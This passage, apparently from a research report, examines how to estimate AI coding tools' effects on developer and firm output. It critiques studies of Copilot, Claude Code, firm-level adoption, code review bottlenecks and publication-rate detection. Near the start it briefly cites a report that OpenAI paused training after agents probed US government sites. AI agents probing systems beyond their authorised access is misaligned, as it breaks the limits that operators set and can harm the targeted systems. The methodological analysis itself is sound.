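Here *s* is the share of person *i*'s work that she did with the tool before the pause, and α is the fall in everyone's output during the pause for reasons other than losing the tool. If people with a share of 60% produce 28% less and people with a share of 10% produce 13% less, the 15-point difference in output comes from a 50-point difference in share. That makes α 10% and β 30%, where β is the estimated loss from lacking the tool for someone who did all her work with it.

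The calculation assumes that the other disruption hits both groups equally. If the training runs that stopped belonged mostly to heavy users, β will be too high. With records of users' computing power and duties, analysts could compare heavy and light users who faced similar disruption.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. The company would do best to plan a study before that happens. When it restores access to a tool, it could draw lots to decide which of the teams that have met the security requirements regain it first. If training and computing power stayed the same for all these teams, the difference in output between early and late teams would estimate the effect of regaining the tool. If the company could only reconnect a few teams at a time anyway, staff would not lose access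 for longer than security required.

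## Before and after adoption: usage records of individual developers

Bans and pauses are rare, but developers adopt new tools every week, and software companies often know the date of adoption. An analyst can compare each person's output before and after that date, but the comparison needs a control group. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted 151 commits in four projects before they adopted an agent called OpenHands and 752 afterwards. In one project, commits immediately rose 103-fold, which suggests that the project had barely begun. The paper warns against treating its uncontrolled before-and-after figures as effect sizes.

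### Matching each adopter with an earlier developer

Demirer and colleagues apply difference-in-differences to individual developers, using public GitHub activity and Microsoft's records of who used Copilot. They study three kinds of tool and date adoption differently for each:

- **Autocomplete:** the start of a Copilot subscription in 2022.
- **Interactive agents**, which work alongside the developer: the first use of Copilot's agent mode, or the first upload of the instruction file that Anthropic's Claude Code reads.
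- **Autonomous agents**, which take a task and return finished code: the first pull request that GitHub's agent or OpenAI's Codex opened for the developer.

To match a developer who first used Claude Code on 10 June 2025, the researchers look for developers who opened a pull request on 10 June 2024, were already active 11 weeks earlier and never adopted any of the tools. They then pick the one whose commits over the previous 11 weeks come closest to the adopter's.

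Drawing the control group from a year earlier keeps secret AI users out of it and compares June with June, but the estimate then includes the effects of anything else that changed between the two years. If open-source activity grew faster in late 2025 than in late 2024 for reasons unrelated to AI, the estimate would overstate the tools' effect.

The researchers then estimate the gap between adopter and match for every week from 11 weeks before adoption to 30 weeks after it:

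$$Y^{T}_{it} - Y^{C}_{it} = \sum_{k=-11}^{30} \beta_k\,\mathbf{1}[t - t^*_i = k] + \alpha_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *Y* is a person's commits in week *t* divided by her weekly average before adoption. *T* marks the adopter, *C* marks her match, and *t\** is the adoption week. α accounts for any constant gap between the two. Suppose an adopter goes from 5 commits a week to 12 by week 25, while her match goes from 5 to 5.5. Their ratios are 2.4 and 1.1, so this pair contributes a gain of 130%.

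A plot of the β's is called an event study. If adopters had already been pulling ahead, the points before adoption would slope upwards. In Demirer and colleagues' plots, the trend before adoption is almost flat. Matching on total commits doesn't guarantee a flat trend, so the test is informative, but it covers only 11 weeks.

### How much commits rose

| Weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
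|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 61% | 115% | 85% |
| 11–20 | 40% | 90% | 44% |
| 21–30 | 36% | 109% | 34% |

The researchers prefer the last row because people experiment with a new tool in the first weeks. Their "cumulative" effects of about 40%, 140% and 180% are running totals of that row. The 50% for projects and 30% for releases are totals of the same kind.

No group of developers in the data went through all three steps. The autocomplete figure comes from people who subscribed in 2022, and the agent figures come from people who adopted agents in 2025. If the 2025 adopters all used autocomplete already, the two gains should multiply, for a total factor of 1.36 × 2.43 = 3.3. If none of them did, the total is 2.4. The published figure of 2.8 lies between the two.

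The measured effect of adopting an AI tool can depend heavily on earlier AI use. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) estimates that adopting coding agents raised commits by 36% in projects with no sign of earlier AI use, but by a statistically insignificant 3% in projects that already used AI code editors.

The 180% is also an average of individual percentages, which gives occasional contributors as much weight as full-time programmers. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 50 to 55, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 13%. Among the most active quarter of developers, who averaged 20 or more commits a week, the gains were 21% for autocomplete, 62% for interactive agents and 7% for autonomous agents. Adding these in the same way gives 90%, an uplift in commits of 1.9. Engineers at an AI laboratory are probably more like this group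 than the average adopter is.

Other observational estimates are far lower. *AI and jobs* cites one in which generative AI was associated with only 2.4% more commits.

### When developers choose the moment

A developer who makes 10 commits a week starts a large project and adopts an agent for it on the same day. The project alone would have raised her output to 14 commits a week, and with the agent she reaches 16, while the developer she is matched with for comparison stays at 10.

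Difference-in-differences attributes the developer's whole rise from 10 commits to 16 to the agent, an effect of 60%. The project alone would have raised the count to 14, so the agent's true effect is 16/14 − 1, or 14%. The method assumes that, without the agent, the two developers' output would have followed parallel trends after adoption. Earlier trends can't reveal that this assumption fails, because both developers were steady at 10 until the project and the agent arrived together. Economists call this problem endogenous timing.

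The match must have opened a pull request on the corresponding day, which helps because both people are then in the middle of some work. But Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that deciding to try a new tool may be a stronger sign of busy weeks ahead than opening a pull request. Waiting 21 weeks removes the effect of a short burst of work, but not of a new job or a year-long project.

Measuring autonomous agents by the commits they write can still overstate the gain. By definition, there were no such commits before adoption, so the researchers use no control group for them. If an agent writes code that the developer would otherwise have written herself, the estimate still counts all of it as a gain. The work she avoided does not show up in her own output, which stays steady.

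To see how large the bias might be, the researchers repeat the analysis for two products without AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run, and its adopters upload a recognisable file, as adopters of Claude Code do. The table shows percentage gains in weeks 21–30, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Lines | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
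|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive agents | 741 (19) | 187 (4) | 109 (3) | 65 (2) | 20 (3) |
| Autocomplete | 228 (18) | 51 (5) | 36 (3) | 11 (3) | 10 (4) |
| Docker | 183 (31) | 68 (6) | 23 (4) | 22 (4) | 12 (5) |
| GitHub Pro | 179 (81) | 26 (16) | 14 (11) | −23 (15) | 8 (15) |

Even if Docker did nothing for output and its 23% were all bias, subtracting it would still leave an 86% effect of interactive agents on commits. Demirer and colleagues treat Docker's figure as an upper bound on the bias, but this assumes that people decide when to adopt Docker and when to adopt agents in the same way. Somebody facing an unusually large coding job has more reason to try a coding agent than to try Docker. But the Docker adopters started using it in 2025, and some of them probably started using AI at about the same time, which would inflate Docker's figure.

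Docker's estimated effect is larger than autocomplete's for files, pull requests and releases, so Demirer and colleagues' statement that the other products had much smaller effects at every stage is true of agents on most measures but not of autocomplete. They also cite the 26% gain in the randomised Copilot experiments as support for their autocomplete estimate, but that gain was in pull requests, where their own estimate is 11%. For commits, they estimate 36% and the experiments found 14%.

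The effect on releases is the least certain. The estimate for autocomplete, 10%, is no higher than the 12% for Docker, and the 8-point difference between interactive agents and Docker has a standard error of about 5. The release estimates also leave out developers who hadn't released software in the weeks before adoption, who make up most of the sample. For Claude Code, the estimates cover 2,800 of 17,346 adopters.

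The best evidence that agents raised commits comes from long after adoption. Among people who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, in early 2025, the gain in commits settled over the summer, then rose sharply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November. A busy project around the time of adoption can't easily explain a rise in late autumn. Early autocomplete users, whose tool kept the same model throughout, showed no such increase.

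Measuring output around model releases may be a better design, because developers choose when to adopt a tool but not when its maker releases a new model. In the week of a Claude release, an analyst could compare established Claude Code users with established users of another agent whose model didn't change that week. Such weeks are hard to find. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 eleven days before Opus 4.5 came out and GPT-5.2 seventeen days after.

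### The weak-link explanation

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as review. If *G* is the factor by which output rises at a stage, then with their best-fitting numbers

$$G_{\text{next}} = \left[\,0.75\,G^{-3} + 0.25\,\right]^{-1/3}$$

In the formula, 0.75 is the weight on the previous stage's output. The exponent comes from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human work. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From this, the formula gives factors of 1.54 for files, 1.30 for commits and, three stages after commits, 1.09 for releases, compared with an estimated factor of 1.10 for releases.

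In this model, a tool that wrote unlimited code but helped with nothing else would raise the number of files by 59% and releases by 9%. Tripling the amount of code would produce nearly all of those increases. Agents do better at the middle stages than the model predicts, and the researchers think this is because agents also help prepare commits and pull requests.

The formula's good fit is weak evidence that human bottlenecks explain why the gains shrink from lines to releases. The researchers chose two numbers to match five, and they call the exercise suggestive. The formula also fits Docker. Starting from Docker's 183% rise in lines, it predicts gains of 29% in commits, 19% in pull requests and 9% in releases, compared with estimates of 23%, 22% and 12%. Docker doesn't write code, so the gains may shrink partly because of the way these outputs vary or the timing of adoption.

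App store data provide evidence that doesn't depend on matching. The number of new iPhone apps per month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not increase. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were worse or went unnoticed.

### Comparing Microsoft engineers with themselves

A study can also use the same person in a different week as the control. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, follow 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025. They compare each engineer's weeks of heavy Copilot use with the same engineer's weeks of little or no use, so permanent differences between engineers in skill, role or team can't affect the result.

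Busy weeks still can, because an engineer who codes more will usually both use Copilot more and complete more pull requests. The researchers therefore adjust for hours spent in a code editor and in a web browser:

$$\log E[\text{PRs}_{it}] = \beta_1\,\text{coding hours}_{it} + \beta_2\,\text{browser hours}_{it} + \gamma_{\text{usage level}} + \alpha_i + \delta_t$$

Here α is the engineer's own usual output and δ covers anything that affected all the engineers that week. Compared with weeks without Copilot, engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks with 1 to 41 interactions (suggestions, prompts and acceptances), 39% more with 42 to 164, and 40.5% more with 165 or more.

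Once adjusted for coding time, the estimate measures how much more an engineer completes in the same number of coding hours, rather than in a week. Heilman and colleagues acknowledge this and call their estimate conservative, because it leaves out output from any extra coding done in the time Copilot saves. The estimate is conservative only if engineers use that time to complete more pull requests.

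In the following example, Copilot has no effect on weekly output, but the adjusted estimate shows it doubling:

| | Coding hours | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet week, no Copilot | 10 | 4 |
| Busy week, no Copilot | 20 | 8 |
| Busy week, with Copilot | 10 | 8 |

The engineer completes 8 pull requests in a busy week with or without Copilot. But adjusting for coding time compares her busy week with Copilot to a quiet week without it, because she coded for 10 hours in each. If Copilot saved her 10 hours, the 100% gain is correct for output per coding hour but not for output per week. If she spent those hours outside the code editor, planning and checking the tool's work, she saved no time and the hourly figure is wrong too.

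Adjusting for coding time can also understate Copilot's effect. If a developer codes more because Copilot makes it more pleasant, the adjustment removes the pull requests she completes in the extra hours. Leaving coding time out would bring back the problem of busy weeks, so neither version isolates Copilot's effect on weekly output.

The adjustment may also be too weak. An extra coding hour predicts only 2.2% more pull requests, which suggests that time in an editor is a rough measure of how much work someone is doing. The 21% increase in output associated with light use also seems too large to be an effect of Copilot, since light use means a few dozen interactions a week, many of them just suggestions appearing on screen. More plausibly, weeks with any Copilot use tend to be weeks when developers do the kind of work that ends in a pull request.

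Heilman and colleagues run seven checks, several of them useful. Use of Microsoft's AI assistant for office documents barely predicts the number of pull requests, and an engineer's own Copilot use predicts only 1% to 2% more pull requests from her teammates. The increase in pull requests is largest for those that touch seven or more files, so engineers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

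In one check, however, engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' pull requests in weeks of heavy Copilot use. The researchers take this as evidence that people weren't neglecting reviews to write code. But a tool that mainly helps people write code wouldn't obviously increase reviewing, so these may simply have been productive weeks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of another company, similarly cautions that its heavy users' high output may be a cause of their AI use as much as a result.

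### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

Murphy-Hill and colleagues study Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that engineers run by typing commands. They compare engineers who used either tool between 5 and 11 January 2026 with colleagues who never did.

The researchers divide the non-users at random into ten groups. A statistical model then combines the groups' daily pull requests into a series that tracks the adopters' pull requests as closely as possible over the previous 15 months. The model continues that series to the end of April to predict how many the adopters would have merged without the new agents. The adopters merged 24.0% more than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

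Copilot was already available in Microsoft engineers' code editors, so 1.24 is the uplift in merged pull requests over earlier AI tools, not over working without AI. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a decline well within the margin of error. Murphy-Hill and colleagues contrast this with a study of Cursor by He and colleagues, in which open-source projects' early gains had disappeared by the third month.

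To test the model, the researchers pretend that the rollout began on a placebo date, 6 October 2025, and find a change of −1.1% (interval −10.6% to 8.6%). This shows that adopters and non-adopters weren't already diverging in the autumn. No placebo date can show whether engineers adopted an agent *because* they had a demanding project starting in January, since they didn't choose to adopt anything on that date. Applying the method to a tool without AI, as Demirer and colleagues did, would be more informative.

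The second part of the study compares engineers with themselves. They merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50% more when they used them on five days or more. This analysis doesn't adjust for coding time, and how many days engineers use the agents depends heavily on how many days they work. An engineer who merges one pull request every working day and always has an agent open would merge five in a full week and two in a week with three days' leave, even if the agent had no effect on output. Murphy-Hill and colleagues accept that heavier use may coincide with easier work and interpret the pattern as an association.

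The two sets of records also differ on which tools help most. At Microsoft, the rise during weeks with any use was 25% for Copilot CLI and 11% for Claude Code. Among GitHub developers, commits rose 199% for Claude Code adopters and 43% for adopters of Copilot's agent mode. These differences probably reflect who uses each tool, and for what, more than the tools themselves. Everyone who wrote the two Microsoft studies worked for the company, which sells Copilot.

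The 24% estimate is the most credible of the Microsoft estimates because it uses a comparison group and covers four months. It is still an upper estimate if engineers tended to adopt the tools when they had more work to do. The 40.5% estimate depends on an adjustment that could make it too high or too low.

### What more commits mean for research

A commit in an AI laboratory might add a new training method or change one number before an experiment. Someone who decides not to run a useless experiment may save a month of computing power without making a commit.

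Demirer and colleagues suggest that their model could include a stage for design or ideas, where AI proposes options and a person selects among them. Treating research results as a stage after commits gives a rough idea of how much the coding gains might raise research output. No study has estimated the elasticity of substitution for this stage, so the table uses two illustrative values and keeps the weight of 0.75 on code.

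| Factor for commits | Factor for research results, elasticity 0.25 | Factor for research results, elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (most active developers) | 1.41 | 1.60 |
| 2.8 (average of all developers) | 1.52 | 2.09 |

The two commit estimates give similar gains with an elasticity of 0.25, because human judgement limits the gain in both cases, but the gains differ much more with an elasticity of 0.75. Better records of commits would narrow the range between the commit estimates, but determining the elasticity requires data on research output.

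## Whole firms: code review, spillovers and a mandate to double output

Developers at the same firm share reviewers, so one person's extra code can slow down everybody else. For example, a firm's developers might each merge 10 pull requests a month until half of them adopt an agent and start merging 13. Their extra code lengthens the review queue, and the other half now merge only 9. Comparing the two halves gives a gain of 13/9 − 1, or 44%, but the firm's average has risen only from 10 to 11 per developer, a gain of 10%.

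If a share *p* of developers adopt, and adoption multiplies their output by *a* and their colleagues' output by *s*, then

$$\text{comparison of colleagues} = \frac{a}{s} \qquad\qquad \text{effect on the firm} = pa + (1-p)s$$

Choosing the adopters at random would not help, because the tool has changed the output of the comparison group.

If the longer queue also cuts adopters' output by 10%, they would have merged 14.4 pull requests without it. The 44% is then the gain for a single developer who adopts alone while the queue stays the same. The gain if everyone adopts depends on how much longer the queue gets. If it then cut output by 20%, each developer would merge about 11.6 pull requests, a gain of 16%.

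Comparing whole firms accounts for any delay that developers cause each other, since that delay affects their firm's total output. But there are far fewer firms than developers, and a firm that adopts a tool still has employees who never use it.

### Firms that adopt at different times

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) use about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026 to compare 718 firms. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The dataset combines code changes with calendars, staff records, AI usage logs and tasks from Jira, a program for planning and tracking work.

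Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, with firms that adopt later or never as the control group. They study assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, separately from agents.

An ordinary regression can go badly wrong when adoption is staggered and the effect grows over time. In this example, a tool raises output by 10 in the first quarter of use and by 30 in the second, and output would otherwise stay at 100:

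| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, adopts in quarter 2 | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Firm B, adopts in quarter 3 | 100 | 100 | 110 |

In quarter 2, A gains 10 and B gains nothing, so the estimated effect is 10. In quarter 3, B adopts and gains 10, but A's output rises by another 20 because the tool's effect is still growing. With A as the control, the tool appears to lower B's output by 10. A regression with a fixed effect for each firm and each quarter averages the two comparisons and gives an estimate of zero, although both firms gained.

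Newer estimators keep firms out of the control group once they have adopted the tool. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method compares each group of adopters only with firms that haven't adopted yet. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess's method uses observations from before adoption to predict what adopters would have produced without the tool. Neither method could estimate an effect for quarter 3 in this example, because every firm has the tool by then.

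### More code, but little sign of more software

| | Firms adopting assistants | Firms adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Jira tasks and projects completed | Small, not significant | Small, not significant; a rise above 12% ruled out |

These gains in code are smaller than most estimates for individual users. Chen and Stratton think this is because the figures average over everyone at a firm that has adopted a tool, including people who don't use it. If 40% of engineers used an assistant and it had no effect on the others, a 5% rise across the firm would mean an average rise of 12.5% among users.

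A Jira task counts as completed once the code is in use, which happens after the pull request is merged. Pull requests rose by 23% and completed work by at most 12%, so about half of the gain or less reached completed work, ignoring the margin of error on the 23%. The true share could be much lower. If only one sixth of the 20% gain in commits reached completed work, as Demirer and colleagues found for releases, completed work would rise by about 3%, which Chen and Stratton's data probably couldn't distinguish from zero.

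The number of completed tasks could understate output if engineers took on bigger tasks. Chen and Stratton checked this by using machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time. The check can't detect work that nobody entered in Jira, such as a small tool an engineer builds for her own use. Managers may also plan a fixed number of projects per quarter, which would keep the number of completed tasks from rising quickly even if engineers had time for more.

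Firms could also have produced the same amount with fewer people. For agents, the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but the number of engineers could have fallen by as much as 13.8%. A firm that completed 12% more tasks with 13.8% fewer engineers would complete 30% more tasks per engineer. Both extremes are unlikely to hold at once, but the data on engineers are too noisy to show that output per engineer barely changed.

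### Are adoption dates unrelated to growth?

The design assumes parallel trends between firms that adopt early and firms that adopt late or never. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend on procurement. A firm has to gather information, get security and legal approval, and run a small pilot. The time this takes varies widely, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with growth.

This is a reasonable argument about how long procurement takes, but a firm also chooses when to start. It might start because it has just raised money and plans to build a lot, or because it wants to cut costs. A firm in a hurry can also push its lawyers to work faster. A new head of engineering might buy an agent and reorganise the teams in the same month, and the agent's estimated effect would then include the effect of the reorganisation.

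The employment results partly test whether booming firms tended to adopt agents first. If they did, their headcount should have grown faster than other firms' after adoption. Chen and Stratton instead find an effect on total employment close to zero, with a narrow margin of error. Agents could have hidden faster growth by reducing hiring about as much, but that would be quite a coincidence. The test is less informative about short bursts of work, which firms can handle without hiring anyone.

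Procurement records would allow a better test. If two firms began evaluating an agent in January, and one approved it in March and the other in September, an analyst could compare their output from March to September. Both firms wanted the agent at the same time, so they would differ only in how long approval took. The analyst could also repeat the main analysis using the dates when firms bought software unrelated to coding, which would show whether firms tend to buy things when they are about to grow.

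### How review limits output

After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton explain the low pass-through with a model in which AI changes both the amount and the quality of the code that reaches reviewers. A much simpler version shows why quality matters:

$$\text{approved} = \min\left(\text{submitted},\ \frac{\text{reviewer hours}}{\text{hours per review}}\right)$$

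| | Submitted | Reviewer hours | Hours per review | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 110 | 1.0 | 100 |
| With agents, same quality | 123 | 110 | 1.0 | 110 |
| With agents, each review takes 10% longer | 123 | 110 | 1.1 | 100 |

If code quality stays the same, 23% more code gives the firm only 10% more output, because reviewers run out of time. If each change also takes 10% longer to review, the gain disappears.

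Longer reviews are good evidence that reviewers have more to do, but they don't prove that review is the main limit on output. A firm could also be short of decisions about what to build or time to test it. In a post about a preliminary version of the study, Jellyfish lists several such explanations, including that firms use AI mainly for low-risk maintenance. The post also says code quality did not seem to be suffering, but the later finding about revisions makes that less reassuring, at least for agents.

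### One company's mandate to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and colleagues, examines a single firm in much more detail. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

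Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged changes and includes engineers with no output that month, rose by a factor of 2.31. Hiring doesn't explain the increase, because the 246 developers who were active throughout raised their output by a similar factor.

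How much of this AI caused is far less certain. The researchers compare developers' output before and after their first use of Cursor or Claude Code, with 113 developers who never used either tool as part of the control group:

| Estimate | Factor for monthly pull requests |
|---|---|
| Raw increase | 2.09 |
| Average effect of adoption, ordinary regression | 1.42 |
| The same, adjusted for each calendar month | 1.22 |
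| Callaway and Sant'Anna's method | 1.18 (not significant) |
| Borusyak and colleagues' method | 1.14 (p < 0.10) |
| Adoption plus accumulated use by April 2026, adjusted for each calendar month | 1.46 |

The researchers' main estimate is 1.46. About 70% of it, on a log scale, comes from a link between a developer's output and the amount of AI-written code they have accumulated. The researchers call this link an association because developers whose output is growing for other reasons will also accumulate AI-written code faster. The jump in output at adoption alone is about 12%.

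They argue that the two newer estimators give figures that are too low because both treat the company's steep rise in output in early 2026 as an effect of the calendar rather than of AI. That is right only if AI caused the rise among people classed as non-adopters. There is some evidence that it did, since 36 of these 113 people had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. Reclassifying them, and correcting some other adoption dates, raises the ordinary estimate from 1.42 to 1.51. But output could also have risen for reasons unrelated to AI, and it would be correct to exclude that part of the rise.

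Because developers at the company share reviewers, the comparison has the same problem as the 44% example. A longer review queue would slow non-adopters and make AI look more useful. The company later automated much of its reviewing, which may have helped both adopters and non-adopters, and comparing the two groups would miss any gain they shared. So neither 1.46 nor 2.09 measures AI's effect on the company as a whole.

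The researchers call their results an "upper envelope" because the company was unusually well placed to benefit. It was young, had many new projects and set no limit on AI spending. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, reaching nearly $20 per pull request. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This makes 2.09 a plausible ceiling for ordinary software companies using tools of that period, but not for AI laboratories, which may have newer code and earlier access to better models.

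### When a count becomes a target

People who know their employer is counting pull requests can produce more of them without doing more work. A developer who normally makes 20 changes a month can split each one in two and report 40. She can also choose quick fixes over a difficult redesign, or submit changes she would once have thought not worth making. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

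Splitting work should have made pull requests smaller, but the median size grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Larger pull requests don't rule out splitting, though, because AI often writes longer code than a person would. If it needs 120 lines for a change that used to take 50, a developer could submit the change as two pull requests of 60 lines each. The number of files per pull request barely changed, which is better evidence against splitting because it depends less on the length of the code.

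The timing also suggests that the target was not the main cause. Output rose by only about 10% at the date of the mandate, and most of the gain came after individual developers began using AI. But the timing can't rule out that an ambitious developer started using AI and working toward the target in the same month.

Developers also worked somewhat more. Active days per month rose from 14.1 to 15.2, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The researchers estimate that the extra days account for at most a fifth of the gain by April 2026.

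At that month's level of AI use, the estimated increase was 2.1 times for new features and 2.6 times for bug fixes. More fixes could mean that developers cleared old problems, or that AI-written code created new ones. After adjusting for how often developers normally made fixes and new features, the researchers found that an AI-written change was no more likely to be followed by a fix than by a new feature. But they didn't check whether the fix concerned the same code. They also had no data on releases or completed tasks, so the company may have doubled its pull requests while delivering only slightly more software to customers.

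### What happened to reviewing

The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Reviewers did not keep up by reading twice as much code carefully:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

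If these shares apply to the company's whole output, the number of changes that drew a written comment rose about 1.7-fold, while the number without one rose fourfold. The company kept output growing by letting more code bypass its human reviewers. Changes that still got a careful human review took longer. The slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the increase in volume, 114 at the peak and about 73 in 2026.

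The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But reversals are a crude measure, because they don't capture unnoticed security flaws or code that will be hard to change later.

Automated review doesn't necessarily make reviewers' jobs easier. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of a large multinational company, found that developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up. Overloaded developers may have been the first to try it, which would hide some of the benefit.

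### Bottlenecks in an AI laboratory

An AI laboratory would share some of these limits, because its engineers also review each other's code and it has to test a product before deploying it to customers. A research script for a single experiment may need hardly any review, but an error in the code for a large training run could waste weeks of computing power. Laboratories may be quicker than other firms to drop human review. *Level Up!* names OpenAI among the companies that have built "agent-driven factories" for software, with little or no human involvement.

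Laboratories have an additional bottleneck in the queue for computing power. No study appears to have measured how AI tools affect these queues, but a textbook model shows how sensitive they can be. If jobs arrive at random at a single shared machine, and their running times also vary randomly, then

$$\text{average wait} = \frac{u}{1-u} \times \text{average running time}$$

where *u* is the share of time that the machine is busy. For experiments that run for a day on average, the wait is four days when the machine is busy 80% of the time and nine days when it is busy 90% of the time. So 12.5% more experiments would more than double the wait. Real clusters have many machines and let urgent jobs go first, so their waits would differ, but delays still grow quickly as they approach full capacity.

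This can slow down an individual project even when agents make the researcher much faster:

| Days per experiment | Without agents | With agents | With agents and 12.5% more experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Waiting for the machine | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Running | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Analysing | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 8 | 13 |

In the last column, the researcher's own work takes half as long, but she gets her result two days later than without agents. The laboratory still completes 12.5% more experiments, and she can prepare another one while she waits. The delay would do the most harm in a project where each experiment depends on the previous result, because she couldn't start the next one while she waited.

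## Research papers as output: publication rates after scientists take up language models

Faster experiments help a laboratory only if they produce findings, which outsiders usually learn about through papers. Papers are a more direct measure of research than commits, because each one requires choosing a question, gathering evidence and interpreting it. They also list their authors and dates. Much of machine learning research appears on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, so analysts can track thousands of researchers there without asking any company for data.

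Papers rarely state whether an author used a language model, so analysts have to infer it from the wording. This inference can make output appear to rise even when the tool has no effect.

### Inferring AI use from abstracts

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million preprints from arXiv, 221,000 from bioRxiv (life sciences) and 676,000 from SSRN (mainly social sciences and law), all posted up to June 2024.

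To build a detector, they took abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. The word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites show how likely any sentence would be in each kind of text. For a new abstract, the detector estimates α, the share of sentences that a model wrote or rewrote:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \arg\max_{\alpha} \sum_j \log\left[(1-\alpha)\,P(x_j) + \alpha\,Q(x_j)\right]$$

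Here *P* is the probability of sentence *j* in human writing, and *Q* is its probability in the model's rewrites. A paper counts as AI-assisted if α exceeds 0.1.

The analysis covers researchers with at least four papers between 2018 and 2021. An author counts as an adopter from the month of their first AI-assisted paper onward. The comparison group consists of authors with no such paper by June 2024, each assigned a randomly chosen adoption month. A difference-in-differences regression compares how the two groups' monthly preprint counts changed between January 2022 and June 2024.

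The detector misses people who use AI only for code or analysis, and those who heavily edit its text. It also counts everyone on a paper as an adopter, even if only one co-author used the tool. Liang (2025), who helped develop the method, notes that many uses are too subtle to identify in individual papers, even where trends across many papers are visible.

| Estimated rise in preprints | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
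|---|---|---|---|
| All authors | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |
| Fewer earlier papers | 44.4% | 57.0% | 63.1% |
| More earlier papers | 33.9% | 52.0% | 60.0% |

The figures come from the study's supplement. For Asian-named authors at Asian institutions on arXiv, the supplement lists 37.7% and the main article lists 43.0%. Kusumegi and colleagues think people writing in a second language gain most because writing takes them more time.

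The arXiv estimates leave out five core AI categories, including machine learning, because AI research was growing rapidly for other reasons. Including them raises the overall estimate from 36.2% to 47.6%. It may be higher because AI researchers gained more from language models, or simply because their field was growing. The study gives no overall estimate for computer science.

### How the dating method creates a rise

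Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) show in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that dating a scientist's adoption of language models by their first paper flagged for language model use produces a rise in measured publication rates after adoption, even if the models have no effect on output.

Suppose a researcher posts an average of one paper a month, at random times, and the detector flags one in five of her papers by chance. She then averages 0.8 unflagged papers and 0.2 flagged ones a month. The month before her first flagged paper contains no flagged papers by definition, so it averages 0.8 papers. Later months can include both kinds, so they average one paper. Her output appears to rise by 25%, although her actual posting rate has not changed.

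In general, if the detector flags a share *p* of papers and papers arrive independently,

$$\text{spurious rise} = \frac{1}{1-p} - 1$$

Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 researchers whose output never changed. A standard significance test found a positive effect 99.8% of the time when they dated adoption by the first flag, but only 4.9% of the time when they chose the dates at random. They then rebuilt the arXiv analysis and replaced the detector with rules that carry no information about AI use:

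| Rule for flagging a paper | Average coefficient after adoption | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| AI detector | 0.36 | 43% |
| Abstract contains "data", "paper" or "find" | 0.37 | 45% |
| Random choice | 0.30 | 35% |
| AI detector, applied before ChatGPT existed | 0.11 | 12% |

By this method, using the word "data" appears to raise output about as much as using a language model.

The artefact could also explain some of the differences between groups of authors. It grows with the share of papers flagged, so a group with 30% of its papers flagged would show a spurious rise of 43%, and a group with 15% flagged would show one of 18%. If authors in Asia use language models more to help with their English, or if the detector more often misclassifies their own writing as a model's, their estimated gain would be larger even if nobody's output had changed.

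### What remains after the correction

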